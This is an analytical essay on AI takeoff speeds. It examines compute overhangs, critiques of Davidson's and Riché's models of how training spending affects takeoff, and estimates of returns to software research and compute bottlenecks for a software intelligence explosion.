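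The first updates Davidson's own numbers. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fourfold a year from July 2022 to the end of 2026, matching the growth rate for notable models, it rose by 4^4.5, or 2.7 OOMs, to about 10^27 FLOP. The world's stock of chips also grew, which made room for larger runs. If the stock grew as slowly as Davidson expected, fivefold by 2030, it gained about 0.4 OOMs over the same period. If it grew 2.6-fold every year, it gained 1.9 OOMs.

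room used with slow growth in chips = 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3 OOMs

room used with fast growth in chips = 2.7 − 1.9 = 0.8 OOMs

This leaves between 0.7 and 3.2 of the original 3 to 4 OOMs. The upper figure is probably too high, because the 2.6-fold rate is for AI computing capacity, while Davidson's stock also included graphics chips in gaming computers, which are unlikely to have multiplied so fast.

The second calculation starts from a company's budget. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024, so a $400 million run would use about 6% of that. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had a tenth of the world's AI chips. The run would then have used 0.6% of the world's AI computing power for the year. Davidson's cap is 10%, about 17 times more, so 1.2 OOMs of room would remain. The room would still be between 1 and 2 OOMs if OpenAI had anywhere from 2% to 17% of the world's AI chips.

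A reasonable estimate is therefore that 1 to 2 OOMs are left, so 1 to 3 of the original 3 to 4 are gone. This is about what Davidson expected for 2030. Some of the apparent fall comes from counting only AI chips in the second calculation, but those are the chips a developer in a hurry could use.

A single company could not use all of the remaining room. If OpenAI had stopped everything else and put all its chips into one four-month training run, that run could have used a third of its annual computation instead of 6%, a gain of less than 0.8 OOMs. To go further, OpenAI would have needed chips from its competitors, who would have wanted to keep them for the same reason that OpenAI wanted more. A merger or a government could still have brought the chips together.

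The room also matters less now, because everything else is growing faster. Suppose computing capacity keeps rising 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the rate that Genewein and colleagues gave. These add up to about 0.9 OOMs a year, even if the largest run takes a constant share of the world's chips. Davidson's simple calculation, again with 1 OOM of the gap covered by a rising share, then gives

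3 OOMs / 0.9 OOMs per year ≈ 3.4 years

instead of eight. With no room to raise the share at all, it gives about four and a half. Spare chips shorten this takeoff by about a year, whereas at Davidson's original rates they would have shortened it by two and a half. But if the supply of chips slows down, the unused share becomes more important again.

### Objections to the model

The most serious criticism concerns the effective FLOP gap, because the results depend on it so heavily. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer objected that much of Davidson's evidence measures the wrong thing. The gap should run from the useful task that is easiest for AI to the one that is hardest. How quickly AI improves at one game, or how intelligence varies with brain size, is weak evidence of how much harder some jobs are than others. The reviewer compared human work to a landscape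 with water rising over it, an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec. As AI improves, the water covers the low ground first, and the gap depends on how much higher the peaks are.

The reviewer also thought Davidson should not have averaged his estimates. If brain size shows the gap is at least 2 OOMs and a comparison of different language tests shows it is at least 4, then it is at least 4. Tasks that require reinforcement learning might add another 4. This criticism is convincing, so Davidson's best guess is probably too low within his own framework. With a gap of 8 OOMs, the updated calculation above gives about eight years instead of 3.4, before counting any help from AI.

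Yet the same reviewer expected takeoff to come sooner and go faster than the model predicts. A new prompting method or design might produce a sudden advance, which the model cannot represent because it treats all software progress as a smooth reduction in the computation needed. Reasoning techniques partly support this, since this one family of methods reduced the pre-training needed by a factor of ten. But developers improved them over several releases, so the gain didn't come all at once.

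Davidson agreed that discontinuities could only make takeoff faster than in his simulations, and he raised his probability of a very fast takeoff by 5 to 10 percentage points to allow for them.

Another problem is in the model's code. Davidson set the requirements for automating 20% and 100% of tasks, and the program works out the other levels from the gap between them. In particular, it sets the requirement for 5% automation at

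(requirement for AGI) / (gap)^(9.5/7)

With AGI at 10^36 FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, AI can automate 5% of tasks at about 10^30.6 FLOP. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute, while the requirement for 20% automation stays the same. AGI moves to 10^39 and the gap becomes 7 OOMs, but the requirement for 5% automation falls to 10^29.5, purely because of the formula. As a result, investors in the model wake up about two and a half years earlier. Davidson argues that if tasks are close together in difficulty above the 20% level, they are probably close together below it as well. That may be true on average, but learning something about hard tasks isn't a reason to change one's estimate of easy ones.

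This also weakens one of the model's more surprising results, that a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner if the requirement for AGI stays the same. In the model, a wider gap means that useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to help with research. But in reality, whatever widens the gap might also slow research. For example, if AI has trouble with jobs that depend on scarce data, it may automate the easy 20% early and still help very little with the rest.

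The model also leaves out data, which Davidson called a significant limitation. It assumes that workers move to new tasks as soon as AI takes over their old ones, a simplification he thought mattered little for takeoff. AI might replace every truck driver and leave many people looking for new work, but it is more likely to take over parts of each AI researcher's job than to eliminate one kind of researcher. He also expected only short delays before developers used new AI in their own research, since they don't have to persuade customers or regulators first.

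His treatment of investment is harder to defend. Companies in the model start increasing their spending faster after wake-up, without comparing costs with expected profits. Davidson acknowledged that AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to raise money for training runs much larger than about $5 billion, however many spare chips existed. That would slow takeoff. Investors have so far been more generous than he assumed, but they could become less so if revenue disappoints.

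The later *GATE* model addresses part of this problem. Greenblatt, who reviewed it, thought it better captured how investors spend AI revenue on more chip factories. This reinvestment matters most in a takeoff that lasts several years, because new factories take at least two years to build. In a takeoff of less than a year, developers would have to rely almost entirely on better software and existing chips.

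## Does spending more on training make takeoff slower or faster?

If spare chips and money can make takeoff sudden, using them up beforehand should make it more gradual. OpenAI has taken this view. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that an AGI built soon would be more likely to bring a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". But in a small mathematical model that Maxime Riché published in late 2023, spending more on training makes takeoff faster if AGI is coming soon.

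### The case for spending early

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is the fullest statement of OpenAI's reasoning. Its two writers had no contact with the company's leaders and did not fully accept the argument, but tried to make it as strong as they could.

One argument for spending more on training now is based on the claim that a slow takeoff is safer, because safety research and regulation have a better chance of keeping up. On this view, takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts soon. The few companies that led the field were all Western, so they could agree to slow down more easily than a larger and more varied group could later. The compute overhang might also be smaller now than in the future, when a new computing technology, a rush of capital or a ban on large training runs could enlarge it. A month during takeoff is also more useful than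 a month before it, since researchers can then study very powerful systems directly and governments tend to regulate what they can already see. A leading company might therefore do best to use up the whole overhang at once, even though AGI would come sooner.

The claim that the overhang is small now is weak. If AGI arrives before developers have pushed their training runs to the limit, they will still have room to scale them up when takeoff starts.

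Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues the opposite, that an earlier takeoff would tend to be faster. AI could speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software can improve fastest, and AI will probably automate that work first, so an early takeoff would rely mostly on software improvements. Also, if each improvement in AI takes a lot of time and money, AGI will come later and takeoff will be slower.

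Both arguments are about which outcomes tend to occur together, whereas a developer needs to know what its own spending would change. If AGI is easy to build, it will probably come soon and takeoff may be fast, but no company can make AGI harder to build by spending less. Riché considered these questions separately and concluded that takeoff might be softer if AGI happens to come soon, but that spending more to bring AGI sooner would probably make takeoff sharper.

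### Three pools and a fixed threshold

Riché used to think that early investment would make takeoff more gradual, and built the model in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* after someone asked why.

The model measures capability in OOMs of effective compute, which come from investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Each of these has a fixed pool of possible gains. Takeoff starts when the total reaches 10^36 FLOP, which Riché describes as roughly the point where AI can automate more than 90% of cognitive work. It ends when all three pools are empty. By "takeoff speed" Riché means the highest speed in that period, which in this model is the speed at the start:

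speed = sum over the three pools of (initial size × fraction left × consumption rate)

Before takeoff, developers use up about 3.7% of what remains in each pool every year. Riché chose that figure to make takeoff start near 2040, as in Davidson's best guess. When takeoff starts, AI takes over most of the work and the basic rate rises 100-fold, a factor that Riché calls arbitrary. The model then divides this rate by a delay for each pool, so that gains that take longer to put into practice come more slowly. The investment pool contains 4 OOMs and has a delay of ten months, although Riché estimated that building a new supercomputer takes 15 months.

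Because takeoff starts at a fixed threshold, each OOM that comes from spending is one that software or hardware doesn't have to supply. Developers who spend more therefore reach takeoff with a smaller spending overhang, since they have less room to raise spending further, but with larger software and hardware overhangs, since more improvements are left to find.

### When does extra spending speed takeoff up?

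This example uses simpler numbers than Riché's. Suppose takeoff starts once hardware efficiency, software and spending have together supplied 10 OOMs. Hardware efficiency supplies 3, so software and spending must supply the other 7. The software pool holds 12 OOMs and drains at 50% a year during takeoff, while the investment pool holds 4 and drains at 20% a year. The table compares a world in which spending supplies 2 of the 7 OOMs with one in which it supplies 3.

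| | Spending supplies 2 OOMs | Spending supplies 3 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Software left at takeoff | 12 − 5 = 7 OOMs | 12 − 4 = 8 OOMs |
| Investment left at takeoff | 4 − 2 = 2 OOMs | 4 − 3 = 1 OOM |
| Speed from software | 3.5 OOMs a year | 4.0 OOMs a year |
| Speed from investment | 0.4 OOMs a year | 0.2 OOMs a year |
| Combined speed | 3.9 OOMs a year | 4.2 OOMs a year |

The extra spending makes takeoff faster because it saves an OOM in a pool that drains quickly and uses up one in a pool that drains slowly. To get the general rule, write S and I for the OOMs left in the software and investment pools, and s and i for their consumption rates. Moving one OOM from software to spending changes the speed from

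sS + iI

to

s(S + 1) + i(I − 1)

and the difference is

change in speed = s − i

With a rate of 50% for ideas and 20% for investment, the shift raises the combined speed by 0.3 OOMs a year. It lowers the speed if developers can put money to use faster than they can find and apply ideas. With an investment rate of 60%, for example, the combined speed falls from 4.7 to 4.6 OOMs a year, and the common view is right.

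The sizes of the pools cancel out of this rule, but we still need them to estimate the rates, since each rate is the share of the remaining pool used up per year. Davidson expects software efficiency to double within a month of the first AGI. One doubling a month is 3.6 OOMs a year. If the software overhang is 6 to 16 OOMs, as Davidson and Houlden estimated, developers would initially use up 23% to 60% of it a year. The room for larger training runs is about 1 to 2 OOMs, and Davidson's guesses for how fast one run could take over more of the world's chips came to 0.33 and 0.48 OOMs a year, so the investment rate is 17% to 48% a year. The software overhang is probably used up faster, but the ranges overlap so much that it is uncertain whether spending more makes takeoff slower or faster.

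The example also holds hardware's share fixed at 3 OOMs. In reality, extra spending brings takeoff forward, which leaves less time to improve chips as well as software. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues gave, a company that spends ten times as much on its largest run as it otherwise would reaches the threshold about 11 months sooner. In those 11 months software would have gained 0.45 OOMs, hardware 0.17 and ordinary growth in spending 0.38. At the start of takeoff, spending is therefore only 0.62 OOMs higher than it would have been. If the hardware pool drains at 10% a year, the speed changes by

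0.45 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.1 − 0.62 × 0.2 ≈ 0.12 OOMs a year

This adds only about 3% to a speed of 3.9.

### The effect of more AI researchers

In Riché's simulation, the trade-off alone also had a small effect. When developers used up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed rose by about 10%, from 25.5 to 28 OOMs a year. But when Riché added the training/inference asymmetry, the same change more than doubled the peak speed, from 24 to 52 OOMs a year.

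The asymmetry enters as an extra factor in the consumption rate for software:

software rate = (basic rate / delay) × (1/33) × investment^(1/4)

The fourth root comes from taking a square root twice. The number of copies that the training cluster can run grows with the square root of spending. Riché then assumes that 100 times as many AI researchers produce ten times as much research, because identical copies partly duplicate one another's work. Each tenfold rise in spending therefore multiplies the software rate by 10^(1/4), or about 1.78. The constant 1/33 keeps the whole factor near one in the baseline case.

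This factor does most of the work. In the invented example, moving one OOM from software to spending now also raises the software rate from 50% to 89% a year, and the combined speed becomes

8 × 0.89 + 1 × 0.2 ≈ 7.3 OOMs a year

The speed has risen by 3.4, and the trade-off between the pools accounts for only 0.3 of that. The direction of the effect is also much harder to reverse. Early spending would slow takeoff only if the investment pool drained at more than 360% a year, enough to use up half of the remaining room in ten weeks.

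In Riché's simulation, the asymmetry roughly doubles the effect of the higher spending. A fourth root doubles when the quantity under it rises 16-fold, or by 1.2 OOMs, which is about what the model's other settings imply. Developers use up about 45% of the investment pool in 16 years at 3.7% a year, and about 83% at three times that rate. The difference is 1.5 of the original 4 OOMs, or somewhat less because takeoff comes sooner.

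Riché's assumption about duplicated work is reasonable and a little cautious. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guesses that research output rises with about the two-thirds power of the number of researchers, rather than the square root. Under that guess, each tenfold rise in spending would multiply the software rate by 2.15. The hardware assumption, that a company can run copies only on the cluster that trained the model, is more doubtful.

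### New chips or old ones?

A company can make its largest training run bigger by buying newly made chips or by taking chips from other work. Riché's factor applies when the company buys new chips. If a company has ten times as many chips and does a training run ten times as large, its model will have about 3.2 times as many parameters, and the chips can run about 3.2 times as many copies.

Moving existing chips into the run has the opposite effect. The company still owns the same number of chips, and it could have used all of them to run copies once AI became good enough at research. The larger run produces a larger model, which takes 3.2 times as much computation per token, so the company's chips can run fewer than a third as many copies. By Riché's rule for duplicated work, this divides the software rate by 1.78. In the example, the software rate drops from 50% to 28%, and the combined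 speed falls from 3.9 to about 2.4 OOMs a year, even though more of the software pool remains.

In practice, customers and experiments would compete with the copies for those chips, so the effect of moving them is probably smaller. But the effect is still a serious problem for the conclusion that more spending sharpens takeoff. Spending does that mainly when it pays for chips and data centers that would not otherwise exist. Most AI spending currently goes to new hardware, which supports Riché's conclusion, but the overhang that people worry about consists largely of existing chips.

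New and existing chips also differ in how quickly a company can use them. A projection in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of computing power adds a year to the time needed to get more. Even so, laboratories may be able to raise training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of what they have. Fivefold is 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs), so if there is room for 1 to 2 OOMs of growth, this would use up 35% to 70% of it each year. By the sign rule, this room is the part most worth using up before takeoff. Unbuilt data centers are less of a concern, since nobody can use them suddenly.

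Davidson made a different objection in a comment on Riché's post. The model has a fixed investment pool, but the real pool doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on producing AI chips. If companies raise spending quickly, takeoff comes sooner and the pool has less time to grow. Davidson concluded that Riché had underestimated the benefits of spending early, and Riché offered to look for a correction.

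For the company that reaches takeoff 11 months early, an investment pool that doubles every two years would be 0.14 OOMs smaller at the earlier date, so the spending would raise takeoff speed by 0.09 OOMs a year instead of 0.12. If the pool grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent investment in AI hardware, the increase is 0.04 OOMs a year. Accounting for Davidson's objection therefore reduces the estimated effect, which was already small, by between a quarter and two-thirds. The spending still speeds up takeoff in both cases, but with the faster growth it would slow takeoff if the pool drained at more than 24% a year, which is well within the plausible range.

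### Does spending leave software behind?

The trade-off depends on extra money making training runs larger without improving software, but developers also spend money on experiments, which do improve it. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats research output as depending on both labor and computation, so adding chips increases output, with diminishing returns.

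In a model like this, a company that expands its whole research budget also uses up the software pool faster. With the exponents from Tadepalli's model, ten times as much research computation makes software progress about 2.8 times as fast. The mix of overhangs at the start of takeoff might then hardly change, and spending more would mainly make takeoff come earlier. Riché's trade-off applies fully only to spending on the largest training run itself, and OpenAI's final training runs used only about a tenth of its research computation in 2024.

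According to METR, two main uncertainties in forecasts of this kind are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate. Riché's model depends on both, because the measure of algorithmic progress determines how much software has already contributed toward the threshold, and the link between effective compute and automation determines where the threshold lies.

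### If spending will reach its limit anyway

Riché's warning applies only if AGI arrives before spending on training has reached its limit. AI is valuable enough that, given enough time, companies would probably raise that spending as far as they can. Suppose they will have used all 4 OOMs of the investment pool by the start of takeoff. In the invented example, hardware still supplies 3 OOMs, so software must supply the last 3 and has 9 left. These numbers, and the number of copies companies can run, are the same whether they reach the spending limit one year before takeoff or ten, so early spending doesn't affect takeoff speed.

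Spending more on training lets researchers study more capable systems for longer before takeoff begins. If the extra spending doesn't affect research on chips and software, neither the speed nor the date of takeoff changes. If it speeds up both kinds of research equally, takeoff comes sooner, but Riché still expects no change in its speed.

With about 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of room left to scale up training today, a takeoff in the next few years would fall under the short-timeline case. For a later takeoff, the distinction is less clear because the growing supply of chips keeps raising the limit.

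### How much weight can the numbers bear?

Riché warned that the model was illustrative and might be wrong in important ways, since it came from only 33 hours of work. The absolute speeds are hard to believe. At 25.5 OOMs a year, effective compute would grow tenfold every two weeks, and at 52 it would do so every week.

Davidson's simulations gave much lower speeds. One year before AI could automate all cognitive tasks, the median doubling time was 0.2 years for software efficiency and 0.3 years for FLOP per dollar, or about 2.5 OOMs a year combined. Davidson's estimate of a doubling a month after AGI gives 3.6 OOMs a year for software alone. Riché's speeds are much higher largely because he arbitrarily assumes that consumption rates jump a hundredfold when takeoff starts. With a tenfold jump, all four of his results would be ten times lower, and close to Davidson's range. The percentage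 changes would stay the same, so only they are worth taking seriously, and the larger one depends on the fourth root.

Riché also tested the idea in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model by making spending on computation grow faster both before and after wake-up. The maximum takeoff speed rose as expected, both with Davidson's best guesses and with a lower requirement for AGI. Riché did not think this was enough to show that the simple model was correct.

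This evidence is also weak because spending that grows faster after wake-up grows faster during takeoff too, which raises takeoff speed directly, even if the overhangs have no effect. A better test would raise spending before takeoff without changing how fast it grows during takeoff. Davidson's model also has a fixed threshold and adds up the same three factors, so agreement between the two models can't show that these shared assumptions are right.

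### Is peak speed the right thing to worry about?

A commenter on Riché's post pointed out that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only when nobody controls it. With strong coordination, developers could go orders of magnitude slower than the technology allows. On this view, the model calculates the maximum speed of takeoff, and a pause might be worthwhile even if it raised that maximum, because it could be used to build institutions that could keep developers below it.

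A reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* objected that companies can make AGI come sooner but can only hope for a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The objection is right about a single company with close rivals, which would lose its lead if it slowed down alone. It is less convincing about a few companies acting together, or a government that can enforce a limit. The effect of early spending on the chances of agreement may therefore matter more than a change of a few percent in the speed limit. If early spending attracts new competitors, it could easily do more harm than removing an overhang does good.

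Peak speed also doesn't measure how much time people have. In the earlier example, a company raises its spending tenfold. If we leave out hardware, the first three OOMs of takeoff would have taken a little over 11 months without the extra spending. The extra spending shortens that by about ten days if we count only the trade-off between software and investment, or by about three and a half months if we also include the fourth-root factor. In both cases, takeoff also starts 11 months sooner.

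One commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time beforehand. At that ratio, losing ten days of takeoff is equivalent to losing about 100 days beforehand, much less than the 11 months lost by starting sooner. Losing three and a half months of takeoff is equivalent to losing almost three years beforehand, which is more than those 11 months. So whether the speed of takeoff or its starting date matters more again depends on how many extra researchers the spending provides. For early spending to be worthwhile at this ratio, it would have to lengthen takeoff by more than a month, and in this example it shortens it.

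Riché conceded that peak speed could be the wrong target. If takeoff would be a million times too fast for human oversight, halving the speed would not help. The *Takeoff speeds report* says that a short takeoff gives rivals less time to catch up, so one company or country is more likely to gain a decisive advantage. That danger depends more on the total time between weak and overwhelming AI than on a very brief burst of speed.

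### Would open-source work slow takeoff?

In Riché's model, work on better algorithms can slow takeoff, because it uses up software improvements that could otherwise be made quickly during takeoff. People worried about AI risk usually regard such work as harmful because it brings dangerous systems sooner. Open-source developers mostly can't afford very large training runs, so they have good reason to focus on efficiency. Riché therefore suggested that a strong open-source community might reduce the risk, despite the greater danger of misuse.

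The evidence on how software improves counts against this idea. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains came from changes that help more in larger training runs. A community without large clusters can find some such changes in theory, but it will have trouble showing that they work, so it may barely reduce the most important part of the software overhang.

Open-source developers also put a lot of effort into reducing the computation needed to run models, and this could make takeoff faster. If they halve the computation a model needs for each token, twice as many copies can run on the same chips. By Riché's square-root rule, software research then becomes 1.41 times as fast. In the invented example, the speed from software rises from 3.5 to 4.9 OOMs a year. That increase of 1.4 is several times the 0.3 saved when one more OOM comes from software and one fewer from spending.

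Following the recommendation could also leave less time before takeoff, because an extra order of magnitude of software efficiency brings takeoff almost a year closer at recent growth rates unless spending falls to compensate. Riché left this drawback out of the model and said that any decision would have to take it into account. Companies already have strong reasons to improve their algorithms, so more people working on the problem might make little difference.

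### Would expensive reasoning slow takeoff?

Riché's more promising suggestion was to make early AI researchers need a lot of computation to run. *Scaffolding* is software that gets more out of an existing model, for example by having it try many approaches, check its work or divide a project among several copies. Suppose a developer could first run AI researchers in 2030, and could run 10,000 of them at once. By using very heavy scaffolding with a weaker model, it might get equally good researchers in 2029, but each would need 1,000 times as much computation, so it could run only ten. By Riché's square-root rule, software research would then go about 32 times slower than with 10,000.

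*COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* (2024) makes a similar argument about long chains of reasoning. Developers can give an existing model more time to think, so a new dangerous ability may first appear in a slow and costly form. Many such abilities are then less likely to appear at once when a company finishes its next large model. A developer could also give a weaker, more trusted model extra computation to help it supervise a stronger one.

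Developers have since adopted long reasoning on a large scale, so this part of the suggestion has come true without any effort to slow takeoff. But the high cost may not last. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, a developer with ten AI researchers in 2029 could run 130 in 2030, about 1,700 in 2031, and 10,000 by late that year. This is much more gradual than going from zero to 10,000 at once. However, the AI researchers would be trying to cut these costs, and even ten of them might find a design that removes most of the extra cost in a single step.

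Falling costs also undermine the assumption that takeoff is fastest at the start. In Riché's model, speed falls from the first day because the pools shrink while the consumption rates stay the same. But if the number of researchers grows a thousandfold during takeoff, the consumption rate for software rises too, and speed can peak years later. The developer might also finish the more efficient model in 2030 as originally planned and be able to run 10,000 copies of it immediately. The expensive researchers would have given everyone a year of warning, but the later peak would be just as high.

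## Can AI use up the software overhang without more chips?

Even a very large software overhang would make little difference to takeoff if AI needed a century to use it up. AI might use it up quickly through a feedback loop. Once AI does the research, better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and these researchers then improve the software further. But good ideas also get harder to find. If the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty, each improvement comes sooner than the last, producing a software intelligence explosion. If the difficulty grows faster, progress slows while much of the overhang is still unused.

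### When does progress accelerate?

The outcome depends on the returns to software research (r), which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input means all the work anyone has ever done on AI software, including this year's.

Suppose r is 1.2 and researchers have done 100 units of work so far. To double software efficiency, they must raise the total by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, to 178 units. To double it again, they must raise the total to 317. The first doubling takes 78 units of new work and the second takes 139, which is 1.78 times as much. But after the first doubling the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the second doubling takes less time:

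length of a doubling / length of the one before = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This ratio is below 1 whenever r is above 1. The table applies it to ten doublings, which make about 3 OOMs.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 283% | About 1,500 years |
| 0.7 | 135% | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 100% | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 6.3 months |
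| 3.6 | 61% | 2.5 months |

If r stayed at 1.2, each doubling would be shorter than the last, and infinitely many would fit into about nine months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r has to fall as the overhang runs out.

The table's ratios hold if twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, every ratio moves closer to 100%. For example, if research output grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, 89% becomes 94% and 135% becomes 116%. This duplication doesn't affect whether progress speeds up or slows down, because estimates of r from past research already include its effect.

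### How high are the returns?

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Eth and Davidson looked for evidence on r by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. For example, if software efficiency doubles every six months and cumulative research doubles every nine, software doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of research, so r is 1.5.

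They settled on a doubling time of about six months for software, a compromise between about eight months for the efficiency of training language models and about four months for the cost of running them. That cost also falls when hardware gets cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which implies an r above 1.

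Estimates of past software progress differ enough to change whether there would be an explosion at all. Suppose cumulative research doubles every nine months, as in the example. If efficiency triples every year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, r is 1.2. If it grows 1.57-fold a year, as Patel and Han measured in small models, r is 0.5.

Counting researchers also leaves out the chips they experiment with. Human researchers had more chips every year, and some of their success came from those chips. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not have that help, so their r would be lower. On the other hand, they would become more capable as well as more numerous, and a count of researchers doesn't capture the gain in capability.

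Forethought's Davidson and Houlden adjusted for both effects later in 2025. They estimated that r was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that progress had a 60% chance of accelerating at first. That probability follows almost entirely from the range, because they spread their uncertainty evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of it above 1. A slightly lower range would have made a slowdown more likely than an acceleration.

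### How many years could fit into one?

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. They assumed that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

The evidence for this initial speed-up is mostly expert opinion. Five AI researchers estimated that such a workforce would speed up AI progress as a whole by 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of AI progress to software, so they converted this to about 10 times for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. Researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow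 them down by only 40%, and AI 2027's forecasters derived a speed-up of 21 times from this. A median of 8 is cautious by comparison, though nobody has worked in a laboratory with 900 times the usual labor.

The simulation then holds the stock of chips fixed and lets software improve until it reaches its limits, 6 to 16 OOMs away.

| Progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting it into a year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
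|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The years in the first column include progress from both new chips and software. To make three years of this combined progress in one year with a fixed stock of chips, AI would have to make six years' worth of software progress. Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact numbers. They were more confident that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as before, but not 30 times as fast without a completely new kind of AI.

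With the median inputs, most of the gain comes from the initial jump, which makes software progress eight times as fast, and the feedback loop adds fairly little. In the simulation, r starts at 1.2, falls by the same amount with each doubling of software, and reaches zero at the limit. It drops below 1 after only a sixth of the possible doublings, or about six doublings if the limit is 10 OOMs away. Even without a penalty for duplicated work, software progress is then only about 1.5 times as fast as it was just after the jump. A large burst of progress is therefore possible even if r starts below 1, although it would fade sooner.

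All of this assumes that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period when some tasks still need people. In that period, better software gets more AI labor out of each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect is essential because the tasks depend on one another. If a million copies could design and run experiments but couldn't judge which results matter, research would be limited by how fast people could judge them.

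### The compute bottleneck

Epoch AI raised a serious objection to the whole idea: experiments need chips. Researchers usually have to try a training method to learn whether it works. If there are 900 times as many researchers but no more chips, each gets a tiny share. They can choose and design experiments more carefully, but once they are doing that as well as possible, the supply of chips limits how much they can learn.

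Davidson set out the economic version of this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It uses a standard formula for combining two inputs, here with equal weights:

speed of software progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute and labor are both 1 today, so the speed is 1 as well. The parameter ρ (the Greek letter rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into the square root of compute times labor, and more labor always helps. If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. When compute stays at 1 and labor grows without limit, labor^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves

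maximum speed = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

This is 32 times today's speed (2^5) at ρ = −0.2 and about 6 times (2^2.5) at ρ = −0.4. The table also applies the formula to the 900-fold increase in labor from Davidson and Houlden's scenario.

| ρ | Speed with 900 times the labor | Speed with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | No maximum |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
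| −1 | 2 | 2 |

Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it pointed to a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, which implies a value of about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that with this value, an explosion based on software alone would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. Other economic estimates that Davidson mentions run from −1.2 to −0.15, so the maximum speed could be about 2 to 100 times today's.

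Davidson thought the most likely values were between −0.2 and 0. With 900 times the labor, research is already three times slower at −0.2 than at 0. He therefore understated the problem when he argued that the choice within this range makes little difference while AI labor is only 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution.

The bottleneck also lowers r. At ρ = −0.2, 1% more labor speeds up research by 0.5% today, but by only 0.2% once there is 900 times as much labor. Since r is proportional to this figure, an r that would be 1.2 without a bottleneck would fall to about 0.5. Research would be ten times as fast as today, but each doubling would take longer than the last. r would already have fallen below 1 when labor passed about five times today's level. If r were 3.6 without a bottleneck, this would not happen until labor had grown about 9,000-fold. So unless the returns to research are high,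 a mild bottleneck can stop an explosion from accelerating well before research nears its maximum speed.

### Could AI researchers get around it?

Davidson's best reply is that researchers need experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labor and experiments then both double, so the formula gives twice the speed for any value of ρ.

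A skeptic can answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so their number depends on the stock of chips. Davidson replied that such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. But developers were also training ever larger models during those years, and Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gains depended on that growth. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have to do without both larger experiments and larger training runs.

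He also questions the use of factory data. The ratio of labor to equipment varies only about twofold in typical studies, but the argument extrapolates from them to changes of a thousandfold or more. Factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best one. Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganize their work to suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize their work within weeks.

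Davidson also doubted that the maximum speed could be below 10 times today's, because a laboratory with unlimited expert labor could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize every program it uses. This is a judgment about a situation nobody has seen, and he admitted that a skeptic could accept a lower maximum. He estimated a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute by at least 5 OOMs in under a year.

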